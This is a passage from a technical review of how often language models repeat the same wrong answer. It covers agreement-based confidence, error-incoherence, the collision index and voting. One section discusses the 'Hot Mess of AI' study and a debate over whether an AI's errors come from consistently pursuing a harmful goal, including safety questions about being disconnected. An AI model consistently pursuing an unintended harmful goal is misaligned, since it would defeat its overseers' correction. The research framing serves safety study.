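| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

They concluded that the number of self-consistent errors stays stable or even increases with model size. That is true between the smallest and largest models, but the number peaked in between. It fell by 21% from Llama 8B to 70B and by 26% from Qwen 7B to 72B. The smallest models probably repeat few errors because their answers vary so much. However, the *share* of errors that were self-consistent rose with each increase in size in both families.

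This shift makes disagreement a weaker sign of error, even as the model becomes more accurate. If the AUROCs for the two types stayed at 0.92 and 0.52, the combined AUROC would fall from about 0.90 to 0.79 as the self-consistent share rose from 5% to 32%. All nine models date from 2024, and the strict definition probably misses some repeated errors, so the trend is more useful than the exact shares.

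### Agreement as a measure of confidence

The agreement rate is a simpler score because it requires no entropy calculation, and many systems already use it to decide when to trust an answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested it on 265,000 samples from three versions of GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, the four-option science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each data entry contains 50 samples for one question.

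Ding found rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was right, over 12 combinations of model, prompt and test. These correlations are stronger than they look, because a majority answer is either right or wrong, so even a score that separated the two perfectly would have a correlation of at most 0.87, and less if right answers were unusually rare or common. Ding's range corresponds very roughly to AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.9. Agreement was more informative on AIME than on GPQA for every model and prompt, probably because AIME questions have far more possible wrong answers.

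The GPQA results show what a threshold would achieve. The last column below follows from the other figures and the overall accuracy in each setting.

| Model and prompt | Entries with agreement of at least 80% | Wrong majorities among them | Wrong majorities among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 59% | 39% | about 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
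| GPT-4.1, direct | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

For the full GPT-4.1, the majority answer was wrong on 52% of all entries and on 48% of those with high agreement (95% interval: 40% to 56%). Requiring high agreement would have excluded almost a quarter of the entries and reduced the error rate by only four percentage points. The threshold worked much better for the mini model when that model wrote out its reasoning.

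Agreement was more useful for deciding how many samples to draw. In a simulation on the same data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing the error rate. Passing low-agreement questions to a larger model worked less well. The best version of that system reached 36% accuracy, while always using the mini model reached 40%.

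Ding's data have several weaknesses. The samples came from 53 students in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. The students did not record the exact model versions or the dates. Some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which makes a correct unanimous answer look like a confident error. Part of the agreement may also have come from a preference for certain option positions.

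Ding later repeated part of the test on 48 GPQA questions, with 20 samples per question and the model versions recorded. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (89% against 82%), and both models answered 48% of the questions correctly. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was again lower for GPT-4.1, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

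Other measures of confidence did not clearly improve on agreement. On 50 GPQA questions for the mini model, agreement correlated at 0.31 with whether the majority answer was correct, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for its estimate of whether the answer was true. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Tests on newer models

Ding also ran a small test on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 88% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, with 20% wrong and a correlation of 0.74 between agreement and accuracy. Opus was right on 58% of the questions, which is surprisingly low for a model of its generation, so the direct-answer prompt or mistakes in the answer key may explain some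 of its apparent errors.

Althoubi ran the largest recent test of entropy over sampled answers, using eight answers per question from eight open models in the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model's AUROC, averaged over five tests, was between 0.83 and 0.88, and agreement worked slightly better when the Qwen3 models' reasoning was off. These scores cover all errors, so they are compatible with the poor results Tan and colleagues found for self-consistent errors alone.

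An error detector can look worse than it is on multiple-choice tests because a model can guess correctly. Althoubi calculated an upper limit on the AUROC by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA questions, where guessing alone would give 25%. Under that assumption, it knew the answers to 18% of the questions, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The best possible detector would rank all the known answers above the errors but do no better than chance on the lucky guesses, so its AUROC would be 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.74. The actual AUROC was 0.61, so guessing would explain about two thirds of the shortfall from a perfect 1.

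Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report a much worse result. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models, which have only learned to continue text, but 0.51 on versions trained to follow instructions. They report this in an analysis of errors to which the model gave an average token probability of at least 95%. For 68.4% of those errors, the instruction-trained models repeated the same false answer in all ten new samples. If the AUROC covers only such high-confidence cases, a score near chance is unsurprising, for the same reason as in Tan and colleagues' test. If it covers all questions, it conflicts with Althoubi's results and with those of Farquhar and colleagues, whose instruction-trained models averaged between 0.78 and 0.81.

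High agreement can also indicate high accuracy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test five times each. All five answers agreed on 92.8% of the questions, and the majority answer was right on 99.0%. About ten majority answers were wrong, so at most about 1% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The paper calls the errors that leading models make on this test "deterministic", but many of GPT-5's were not, since majority voting corrected 18 of the roughly 28 questions that the first sample got wrong.

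The same problem occurs in programming. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) groups programs by their behaviour, since differently written programs can do the same thing. It finds that GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B often repeat the same incorrect behaviour, which keeps the entropy low. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents several times on each of 50 tasks. GPT-5 failed consistently on 19 tasks and Llama 4 on 33, and the incorrect fixes for these tasks resembled one another more than those for tasks with varying results. A developer who reran such an agent and got a similar fix could easily take the repetition as evidence that the fix was correct.

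### What a user can conclude from the score

A high entropy score justifies distrusting any single sample. If a question has one correct answer and the grouping is accurate, the share of correct samples can't exceed the agreement rate. On Q3, the largest group has 40% of the samples, so a user can tell that at least 60% are wrong without knowing the correct answer. The vote can still be right, as it is on Q3. For a question that matters, the user could look up the answer or ask an expert.

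This reasoning does not apply to questions with several acceptable answers. Ten requests for an example of a prime number could produce ten different correct replies, and the entropy would be at its maximum.

A low disagreement score does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. It indicates that the model will probably give the same answer again, so drawing more samples from the same prompt is a waste of money. Further evidence about whether the answer is right has to come from another kind of check, such as consulting a source, doing a calculation or, if the answer is a program, testing it.

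An operator can check a random selection of low-disagreement answers to estimate how often they are wrong. If 100 unanimous answers contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. If 20 are wrong, unanimity is not enough to establish that an answer is correct on that task. The result applies only to similar questions, with the same model and settings. Unanimous answers from GPT-5 on the law school test were almost always right, while nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong.

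Thresholds can also fail when the model changes. Althoubi trained a system to turn six confidence signals, including agreement, into a probability that an answer was right. When trained on Gemma 3's answers, the system gave probabilities for Olmo 3's answers that differed from the actual accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for a system trained on Olmo 3's own answers. An operator who switches models should check a new selection of unanimous answers before relying on the old threshold.

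## Comparing models and settings by how consistent their errors are

Switching to a new model or turning on a reasoning mode usually changes the error rate, and it can also change how similar the remaining errors are. Researchers have used two measures to compare models on this similarity. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between samples. The collision index is the probability that two wrong samples for the same question give the same wrong answer. In 2026, one study found that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, which suggests that reasoning makes errors less consistent. Another found that turning reasoning on raised the collision index, which suggests the opposite.

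### Splitting error into bias and variance

In statistics, a predictor's bias is the error of its average prediction, and its variance is the spread of individual predictions around that average. Textbooks usually average over models trained on different data, but here the average is over one model's samples for a single question.

Answers such as "1912" and "1915" can be averaged by writing each sample as a list with one entry per possible answer, with 1 for the answer given and 0 for the rest. The average of these lists is the share of samples that give each answer. On Q4 in the invented table, it is 0.3 for the right answer and 0.7 for the wrong one, whereas a perfect model would have 1 and 0. The bias term is the squared distance between those two lists. The variance term is the average squared distance between each sample's list and the average list.

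The two terms add up to the average squared distance between the samples and the right answer. A wrong sample differs from the right answer in two entries, so this total is twice the error rate. Halving both terms makes them add up to the error rate. On Q4, the bias is (0.7² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.49 and the variance is (1 − 0.3² − 0.7²)/2 = 0.21, which add up to the error rate of 0.70.

Over all five questions, the average variance is 0.134 and the average error is 0.48, so the error-incoherence is 0.134/0.48, or 0.28. This estimate is slightly too low because ten samples lie closer to their own average than to the model's true average. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996) warned in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* that estimates based on raw frequencies are biased. Multiplying the variance by 10/9 corrects for this bias and raises the figure to 0.31. With 30 samples per question,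 the correction is only about 3%.

### A vote removes both kinds of variance

Error can also be split into bias and variance using measures other than squared distance. According to *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, there is no generally accepted definition of bias and variance for these other kinds of error, and researchers have proposed significantly different ones. The definition in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss* (Domingos, 2000) is the most useful for predicting votes because it replaces the average answer with the most common (modal) one.

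In this version, the bias on a question is 0 if the modal answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The variance is the share of samples that differ from the modal answer. If the modal answer is right, those samples are all errors, so variance adds to the error rate. If it is wrong, only samples that differ from it can be right, so variance can reduce the error rate.

| Question | Error rate | Bias (squared error) | Variance (squared error) | Bias (modal answer) | Effect of variance (modal answer) |
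|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Q3 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Q4 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 1 | −0.30 |
| Q5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.40 | +0.08 |

The +0.08 in the last row combines two opposite effects. Variance raises the overall error rate by 0.14 through its effect on questions whose modal answer is right, and lowers it by 0.06 through its effect on questions whose modal answer is wrong, so the error rate is 0.40 + 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.48. Voting over many samples always returns the modal answer, so it removes both variance terms and leaves an error rate of 0.40, which matches the voting ceiling of 60% accuracy.

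The share of error attributed to variance therefore doesn't measure how much error voting can remove. The squared-error version attributes 28% of the error to variance, but voting reduces the error rate by only 17%, from 0.48 to 0.40. On Q3, voting also removes the 0.23 that the squared-error version counts as bias, because the right answer is already the most common. On Q4, voting removes the variance but makes the model wrong every time. A test made up only of questions like Q4 would have an error-incoherence of 0.30, and voting would raise its error rate from 70% to 100%.

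With more than two possible answers, only some of the variance around a wrong modal answer reduces the error. Domingos multiplies the variance by the proportion of non-modal samples that are right. In the earlier example, 35% of samples give one wrong answer, 30% give the right one and the rest are scattered. The variance is 0.65, but it reduces the error by only 0.30 because fewer than half of the non-modal samples are right.

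### Why the share depends on accuracy

Error-incoherence also changes with accuracy. If a test scores each sample only as right or wrong, or if every question has just two possible answers, the squared-error version reduces to a simple formula:

error-incoherence = *s* × (1 − ρ)

where *s* is the average accuracy and ρ is the intraclass correlation. This follows from the earlier definitions, because the variance within questions is *s*(1 − *s*)(1 − ρ) and the error rate is 1 − *s*. At a correlation of 0.5, a model with 50% accuracy has an error-incoherence of 0.25, and a model with 90% accuracy has 0.45. A higher value for the more accurate model would not show that its results were any less repeatable from one sample to the next.

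On a single question of this kind, error-incoherence equals the success rate. The error of a model that is right nine times out of ten therefore looks mostly like noise, while most of the error looks like bias if the model is right only three times out of ten. Comparisons of models should therefore report accuracy alongside error-incoherence.

### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) introduced error-incoherence in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how advanced AI might fail. Bias would account for most of the error in a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal, while variance would account for most of the error in a model that behaves erratically, which they call a "hot mess".

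The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and SWE-Bench, in which coding agents fix reported problems in real software. The models also answered safety questions, for example about being disconnected. The researchers drew at least 30 samples per question.

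The formula differed between tasks. For SWE-Bench, they recorded which of a task's unit tests each attempt passed and measured the squared distance from passing them all. For multiple-choice questions, their main version used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. They asked the Claude and OpenAI models for a probability for every option, so a model could express uncertainty in a single answer.

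When a model picks just one option, the KL version behaves quite differently from the squared-error version. It needs a small stand-in for zero probability, and Hägele and colleagues used one in a trillion. With that value, the error-incoherence is very close to the average disagreement rate (one minus the agreement rate) divided by the error rate. For the invented table, that is 0.20/0.48, or 0.42, compared with 0.28 for squared error. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both versions, but figures from different versions are not comparable.

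They did not calculate a share for the modal-answer version. Its variance increases error on some questions and reduces it on others, so there is no single total to divide. In the invented table, ignoring the signs would give 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, which is more than the actual error rate.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of the model's reasoning and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length for all the models they tested on GPQA. On SWE-Bench, it also rose with the number of actions an agent took. Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence on GPQA at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

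Some of the variation on GPQA and MMLU came from changes to the prompt. The 30 samples for each question used ten sets of worked examples, three samples per set, so a change of answer between sets also counted as inconsistency. This can't explain the whole trend, because the researchers also found it on SWE-Bench, where they repeated the same task without changing any examples.

The results for model size were mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but the same or slightly higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with model size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. Tan and colleagues found that larger models repeat a greater share of their errors in every sample. That is compatible with these results because such errors account for only part of the bias.

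The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. These networks learned a single numerical task, so they are weak evidence about how large language models change with size.

Averaging several answers had a more predictable effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of *E* answers. Under squared error, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* while the bias stayed the same. If the variance is 0.134 and the bias 0.346, as in the invented table, averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.013 and the error-incoherence from 0.28 to about 0.04. Averaging produces probabilities rather than the single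 answer a vote returns, so on Q3 the result still has a bias of 0.23 even though its most probable option is correct.

### Criticism of the study and the replies

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the share of error due to variance does not measure how large the error is. The post describes a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. About 99.9% of this model's error is variance, but it could still pursue a harmful goal consistently.

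In a point-by-point response, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, argued that such a model would be much safer than one dominated by bias, since any unintended goal it pursued would vary from one run to the next. Sohl-Dickstein made an exception for a model trained directly on a harmful goal. By this account, the measure describes what failures look like, and their frequency has to be measured separately.

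Comparing the risk from two models requires knowing how much error comes from bias and how much from variance, as well as the share that comes from bias. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10%, half of it from bias, and another has an error rate of 1%, all of it from bias. The second model's errors are more consistent, but its bias contributes only one percentage point of error, compared with five for the first model.

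RobertM also argued that most of the experiments showed error-incoherence falling or staying level as models grew, contrary to the paper's emphasis. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main settings showed a clear rise. These were the small networks and a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. The third setting, the only one that measured errors in language models, gave mixed results, so the study does not establish that larger language models make less consistent errors.

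The name of the measure caused some of the disagreement, because "incoherent" can also describe muddled reasoning. One of the researchers replied under RobertM's post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise term for what they studied. Hägele and colleagues later revised their blog post to say "error incoherence", and the post now describes the relationship between error incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses "coherence" in yet another sense, for whether a model's probability estimates fit together, and finds that the length of a model's reasoning does not predict it.

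The result for reasoning length is stronger, and Sohl-Dickstein called it "extremely robust". Its main weakness is that models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. Under right-or-wrong scoring, though, harder questions would also have to lower the correlation between samples, because lower accuracy alone reduces error-incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues controlled for question difficulty by splitting each question's samples at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves. The same was true on SWE-Bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

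This controls for the question, but it doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency. An attempt may run long because the model has no settled answer, or because the question has more wrong answers that seem plausible after long thought. Length itself is a less likely cause because when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning on a question is therefore a useful warning that the answer may change on a second attempt, but there is no reason to expect a lower reasoning limit to make the errors more consistent.

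### How often two wrong answers coincide

The collision index leaves the right answers out altogether. For a question with *n* wrong samples, of which *n*ₐ give the wrong answer *a*, it is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

The denominator counts the ordered pairs of wrong samples, and the numerator counts the pairs that match. On Q3, the six wrong samples divide into groups of two, two, one and one. Four of the 30 ordered pairs match, so the index is 0.13. On Q4 and Q5, all the wrong samples agree, so the index is 1. Q1 and Q2 each have fewer than two wrong samples, so they are left out. The average over the remaining three questions is 0.71.

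Voting can still work when the collision index is high, because a right answer given in more than half of the samples wins even if all the errors are the same.

The index also depends on the number of possible answers. With two options, it is always 1. With four options, it would be 0.33 if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three incorrect options, and on an open-ended maths problem it can be close to zero. Comparisons therefore need to use the same questions in the same format.

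### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training as well, so comparing the two kinds can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by testing Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a written reasoning phase using the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The study covered 1,171 questions from five tests. It counted each mode of the two Qwen3 models as a separate model and added four others, for a total of eight. Eight samples per question from each gave 74,944 samples, half of them from the Qwen3 comparison.

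The collision index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

(AMC is a mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.)

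If reasoning made no difference, all ten comparisons would show a rise by chance about once in a thousand times. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparisons involve only two models and the same five sets of questions. Six of the ten differences had 95% intervals that excluded zero.

A model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, and its remaining errors tend to be on harder questions. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had at least two wrong samples on 25 questions with reasoning on and on 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes had at least two wrong samples. In all nine comparisons with enough questions, the index was still higher with reasoning on, and the median difference fell only from 0.133 to 0.124. Qwen3-32B on AMC, which originally had the largest difference, was excluded because only seven questions qualified.

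Althoubi also reports that reasoning roughly halved the number of distinct answers on the open-ended tests. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number fell from 522 to 339. This count is weaker evidence than the collision index because, unlike the index, it usually falls when a model makes fewer errors, even if those errors are just as scattered as before.

Results for the other models were similar on MATH-500, where all four reasoning models had a higher index than all four without reasoning. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of 16 pairings. The index could also differ widely within a model family. On MATH-500, it was 0.71 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model and 0.48 for the 7-billion version.

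### Why voting did not get clearly worse

If the wrong samples agree more often, voting should be less likely to recover a right answer that only a minority of samples give. But reasoning also makes such cases less common. For the two Qwen3 models, it cut the share of questions where fewer than half of the samples were right from 37% to 14%. These figures include questions with no right samples, where voting can't help.

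On questions where at least one sample but fewer than half were right, the vote was right 14.4% of the time for the models without reasoning and 9.8% for the reasoning models. More frequent collisions would produce a difference in this direction, but Althoubi treats it only as supporting evidence, because the reasoning models had few such questions and the difference could be due to chance.

For these two models, reasoning also raised accuracy more than voting did, and it used fewer tokens. A single answer averaged about 1,400 tokens with reasoning off and 6,300 with it on. Voting over eight samples with reasoning off used about 11,200 tokens and raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. Turning reasoning on raised the accuracy of a single answer by 10 to 15 points.

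### Why the two studies need not conflict

Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning, mostly in models that were already reasoning, and measured variance as a share of all error. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at the wrong answers. Both measures can rise on the same question, as this invented example shows:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
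| Samples that are right | 25% | 60% |
| Wrong samples | Five answers, 15% each | One answer, 40% |
| Error-incoherence (squared error) | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Collision index | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With reasoning on, the wrong samples all agree, so the collision index rises to 1. The right answer's share also grows from 25% to 60%. This cuts the bias by more than half (from 0.34 to 0.16) but the variance by less than half (from 0.41 to 0.24), so error-incoherence rises too. The vote is right with reasoning on or off.

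The two changes in reasoning can also have different effects. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues, who forced reasoning models to continue past their usual stopping point. The models' answers then became more varied and less accurate. Some reasoning may lead a model to settle on one answer, while much more may make its answers vary again. Neither study tested this directly. A direct test would require measuring both error-incoherence and the collision index on the same samples at several reasoning lengths.

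### Giving confident samples more weight

If the wrong answers agree too often for a plain vote to work, a system could give more weight to samples that seem more reliable. In a confidence-weighted vote, each sample adds a score to its answer, such as the probability the model gave that answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. *CITE* (2026) defines the answer such a vote settles on as the one with the largest expected weight per sample, which is the share of samples that give the answer multiplied by the average weight of those samples.

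On Q4, the wrong answer has seven samples and the right one has three, so the right answer wins only if its samples' average weight is more than 2.3 times that of the wrong samples. On Q5, no weighting can help because none of the samples is right. Weights can also do harm on Q3, where either of the wrong answers with two samples would win if its average weight were more than twice that of the right answer.

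Althoubi tried seven methods of weighting votes on eight models and five tests, making 280 combinations. Six of the methods each used one signal, such as token probabilities, response length or the number of hedging words, and the seventh combined all six. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an unweighted vote after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

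The weighted and plain votes had the same outcome in 98.5% of the 65,576 decisions. In the remaining 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right whenever the weighted vote was wrong in these cases, weighting produced a net gain of 128 correct decisions, or 0.2 percentage points. The weights may therefore have helped slightly, but not enough to matter much in practice.

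The lack of change could be partly because samples for the same question have similar confidence scores. Bahuguna found no detectable difference in answer certainty between right and wrong samples for the same question. The meaning of a score can also change with the reasoning mode. In Althoubi's combined method for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer counted in the answer's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. This reversal is a reason to retest a weighting method after changing the reasoning mode, although it did not occur for Qwen3-32B and the estimates have no confidence intervals.

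Combining the signals did not solve the problem either. When the results included MATH-500, the test used to fit the combined score, its AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of simple agreement. On the other four tests, the average difference was zero.

Other studies have also found little benefit from changing the vote weights. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) weights samples using the geometry of their embeddings and calls the gains over a plain vote small in absolute terms. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) argues that confidence is more useful for weighting votes than for choosing a single response, because voting still lets scattered errors cancel out.

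Althoubi tested weighted votes without discarding any samples. The results therefore don't cover the method in *PETS* (2026), which discards the 30% of responses with the lowest confidence and then weights the rest.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each chain of reasoning off partway, has the model complete it again and gives more weight to answers that reappear. For questions with two possible answers, the paper proves that this weighting can select the right answer even when the wrong one is more common, provided that right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. Whether they do depends on the model and the question, and the extra completions require more compute.

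Testing any of these methods requires many questions. If a weighted vote changes the outcome on 1.5% of decisions, as in Althoubi's data, it will change only about seven or eight outcomes in a 500-question test. Even if six of eight changes were improvements, the result could easily be due to chance.

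## Finding out what a repeated error depends on

If a model gives the same wrong answer in ten samples out of ten, the error is systematic for that prompt, but it may depend on something incidental. In the disaster-planning test, for example, one incorrect workflow received most of the votes under one prompt and almost none under another. To find out what an error depends on, a researcher can change one feature at a time and see whether the error persists. The easiest changes are new random seeds and a higher temperature. Reordering the options, rewording the question or changing the reasoning instruction takes more work, and testing a second model usually takes the most.

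Any of these changes can also make the model worse. Its samples may then give several different wrong answers instead of repeating one, which can be mistaken for evidence about what caused the repeated error. One way to check for this is to apply the same change to questions the model always gets right. If the answers to Q5 in the invented table start to vary but the model still always gets Q1 right, the change probably affected something specific to Q5. If the answers to both questions start to vary, the change may only have made the model less reliable.

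### Repeating the request unchanged

Sampling again with new seeds shows whether the first samples exaggerated how often the error occurs. If the error becomes less frequent, they probably did. If it persists, it has a high probability under this prompt, but the new samples don't show why.

A repeated error will normally appear somewhat less often in new samples, because researchers pick these errors for appearing in every sample of the first batch. An answer with a probability of 80% appears in all ten samples about 11% of the time, but in only eight of the next ten on average. A researcher who changes the prompt between batches could easily mistake this drop for an effect of the change. Every later test therefore needs a fresh batch of unchanged requests for comparison.

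Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, ran this kind of comparison on legal documents. Four systems had to decide whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement. For each of 30 contracts, the researchers sent one request 12 times. They also sent four versions of the request three times each. The versions differed in whether other statements were visible, how many statements the system had to judge and in what order. (Jev is a system that selects from fixed answer choices, and the other three are language models.)

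| System | Same wrong label in all 12 identical requests | Same wrong label in all 12 varied requests | Accuracy, identical | Accuracy, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 80.6% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 81.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 82.5% | 85.3% |

Most of Claude's repeated errors apparently depended on how the request presented the task. The other systems repeated about as many errors when the requests varied as when they stayed the same, so their errors probably had other causes.

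Varying the requests still did little to improve voting. A vote of three changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.4 percentage points with identical requests, and by +0.2 to +1.1 points with varied ones. On 93 further contracts, a vote over varied requests changed accuracy by −1.0 to +0.4 points. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero. On the 93 contracts, between 42% (Claude) and 74% (Jev) of failed answers came from statements that received the same wrong label 12 times, so no vote over those answers could have corrected them.

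### Raising the temperature

If an error persists at a higher temperature, it doesn't depend on the model's usual preference for its most likely words. If the samples give different answers instead, the model can produce alternatives, but they may be no better.

Suppose a model chooses a wrong option with probability 98% and the right one with probability 2%. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these probabilities to about 87.5% and 12.5%. The error no longer appears in every sample, but a vote would still return it. Comparing the wrong answer's lead over the right one at the two temperatures is therefore more useful than checking whether the samples are still unanimous.

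In models that reason before answering, temperature affects the answer mainly by changing the reasoning. Bahuguna measured median odds of 780 million to one for the answer letter, and doubling the temperature would only reduce them to about 28,000 to one.

High temperatures can also add mistakes. In the 2026 competition study, Nitarach ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 50 olympiad-level problems with eight votes per problem. The model solved 38 problems at a temperature of 0.5, 40 at 0.8, an average of 39.3 at 1.0, and 37 at 1.2. These differences are too small to rank the settings, although Nitarach calls 1.0 optimal. The 21 runs at 1.0 had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, and each other setting had only one run.

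### Reordering the options

A model may favour certain positions on multiple-choice questions. If it picked C whenever it was unsure, all its samples would agree as long as the options stayed in the same order. A researcher could detect this by shuffling the options and recording the content of the chosen option instead of its letter. If the model chooses the same wrong answer wherever it appears, the error doesn't depend on the order.

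Ding tested this on 48 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times with the answer options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. With the options reordered, majority accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for GPT-4.1. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time in both the original and random orders.

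Avoiding D can't explain the drop by itself. In the original order, each letter was correct for exactly 12 of the 48 questions, and random reordering would on average keep that balance. A model that avoids D should therefore lose about as much accuracy before the reordering as after it. Chance may have contributed, since the mini model's 95% intervals overlap (0.35 to 0.65 before, 0.19 to 0.41 after). A paired comparison would be a better test because the same questions appear in both conditions. The mini model's accuracy after reordering, 0.29, is also close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, so it is worth rechecking how the analysis matched the shuffled letters to the answer key. A complete mismatch is unlikely, though, because GPT-4.1 stayed well above 0.25.

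The other result doesn't depend on the answer key. The content of the majority answer stayed the same across orders on only 35% of questions for the mini model and 56% for GPT-4.1. Yet in Ding's rerun with a fixed order, the average agreement between samples was 82% and 89% respectively. High agreement on a multiple-choice test may therefore mean only that the model chooses consistently in that particular order.

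A researcher can measure agreement on content by shuffling the options separately for each sample and counting votes by what each option says. Reordering can change the meaning of options such as "both A and B", so questions that contain them need care.

### Rewording the question

An error that persists across several paraphrases probably comes from the information the model has learned or how it represents the subject. If the error disappears, it depended on the wording, unless the paraphrase slightly changed the question.

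The kind of rewording matters a lot. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning. For each type of change, they took the largest fall in accuracy on each test and averaged these falls over the tests. Typos, spacing errors and similar damage lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 percentage points in all eight models. Paraphrases lowered it by no more than 1.2 points in seven of them, but by 5.7 points in GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. Because these figures average the worst cases, a typical change would lower accuracy less.

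Paraphrases are therefore a better diagnostic tool than typos, which often cause new errors. But paraphrases can also make a model look more accurate than it is. GPT-4o wrote these paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's standardised wording could make questions easier.

Ding's main audit offers some evidence that errors persist across prompts, because each student wrote their own prompt. Ding called a question confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 50% of questions were confidently wrong for at least one student. More than half of those (28% of all questions) were confidently wrong for every student who ran them. This probably overstates persistence, because only two or three students ran a typical question, and a question that was confidently wrong for the only student who ran it counts as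 confidently wrong for every student.

### Changing the reasoning instruction

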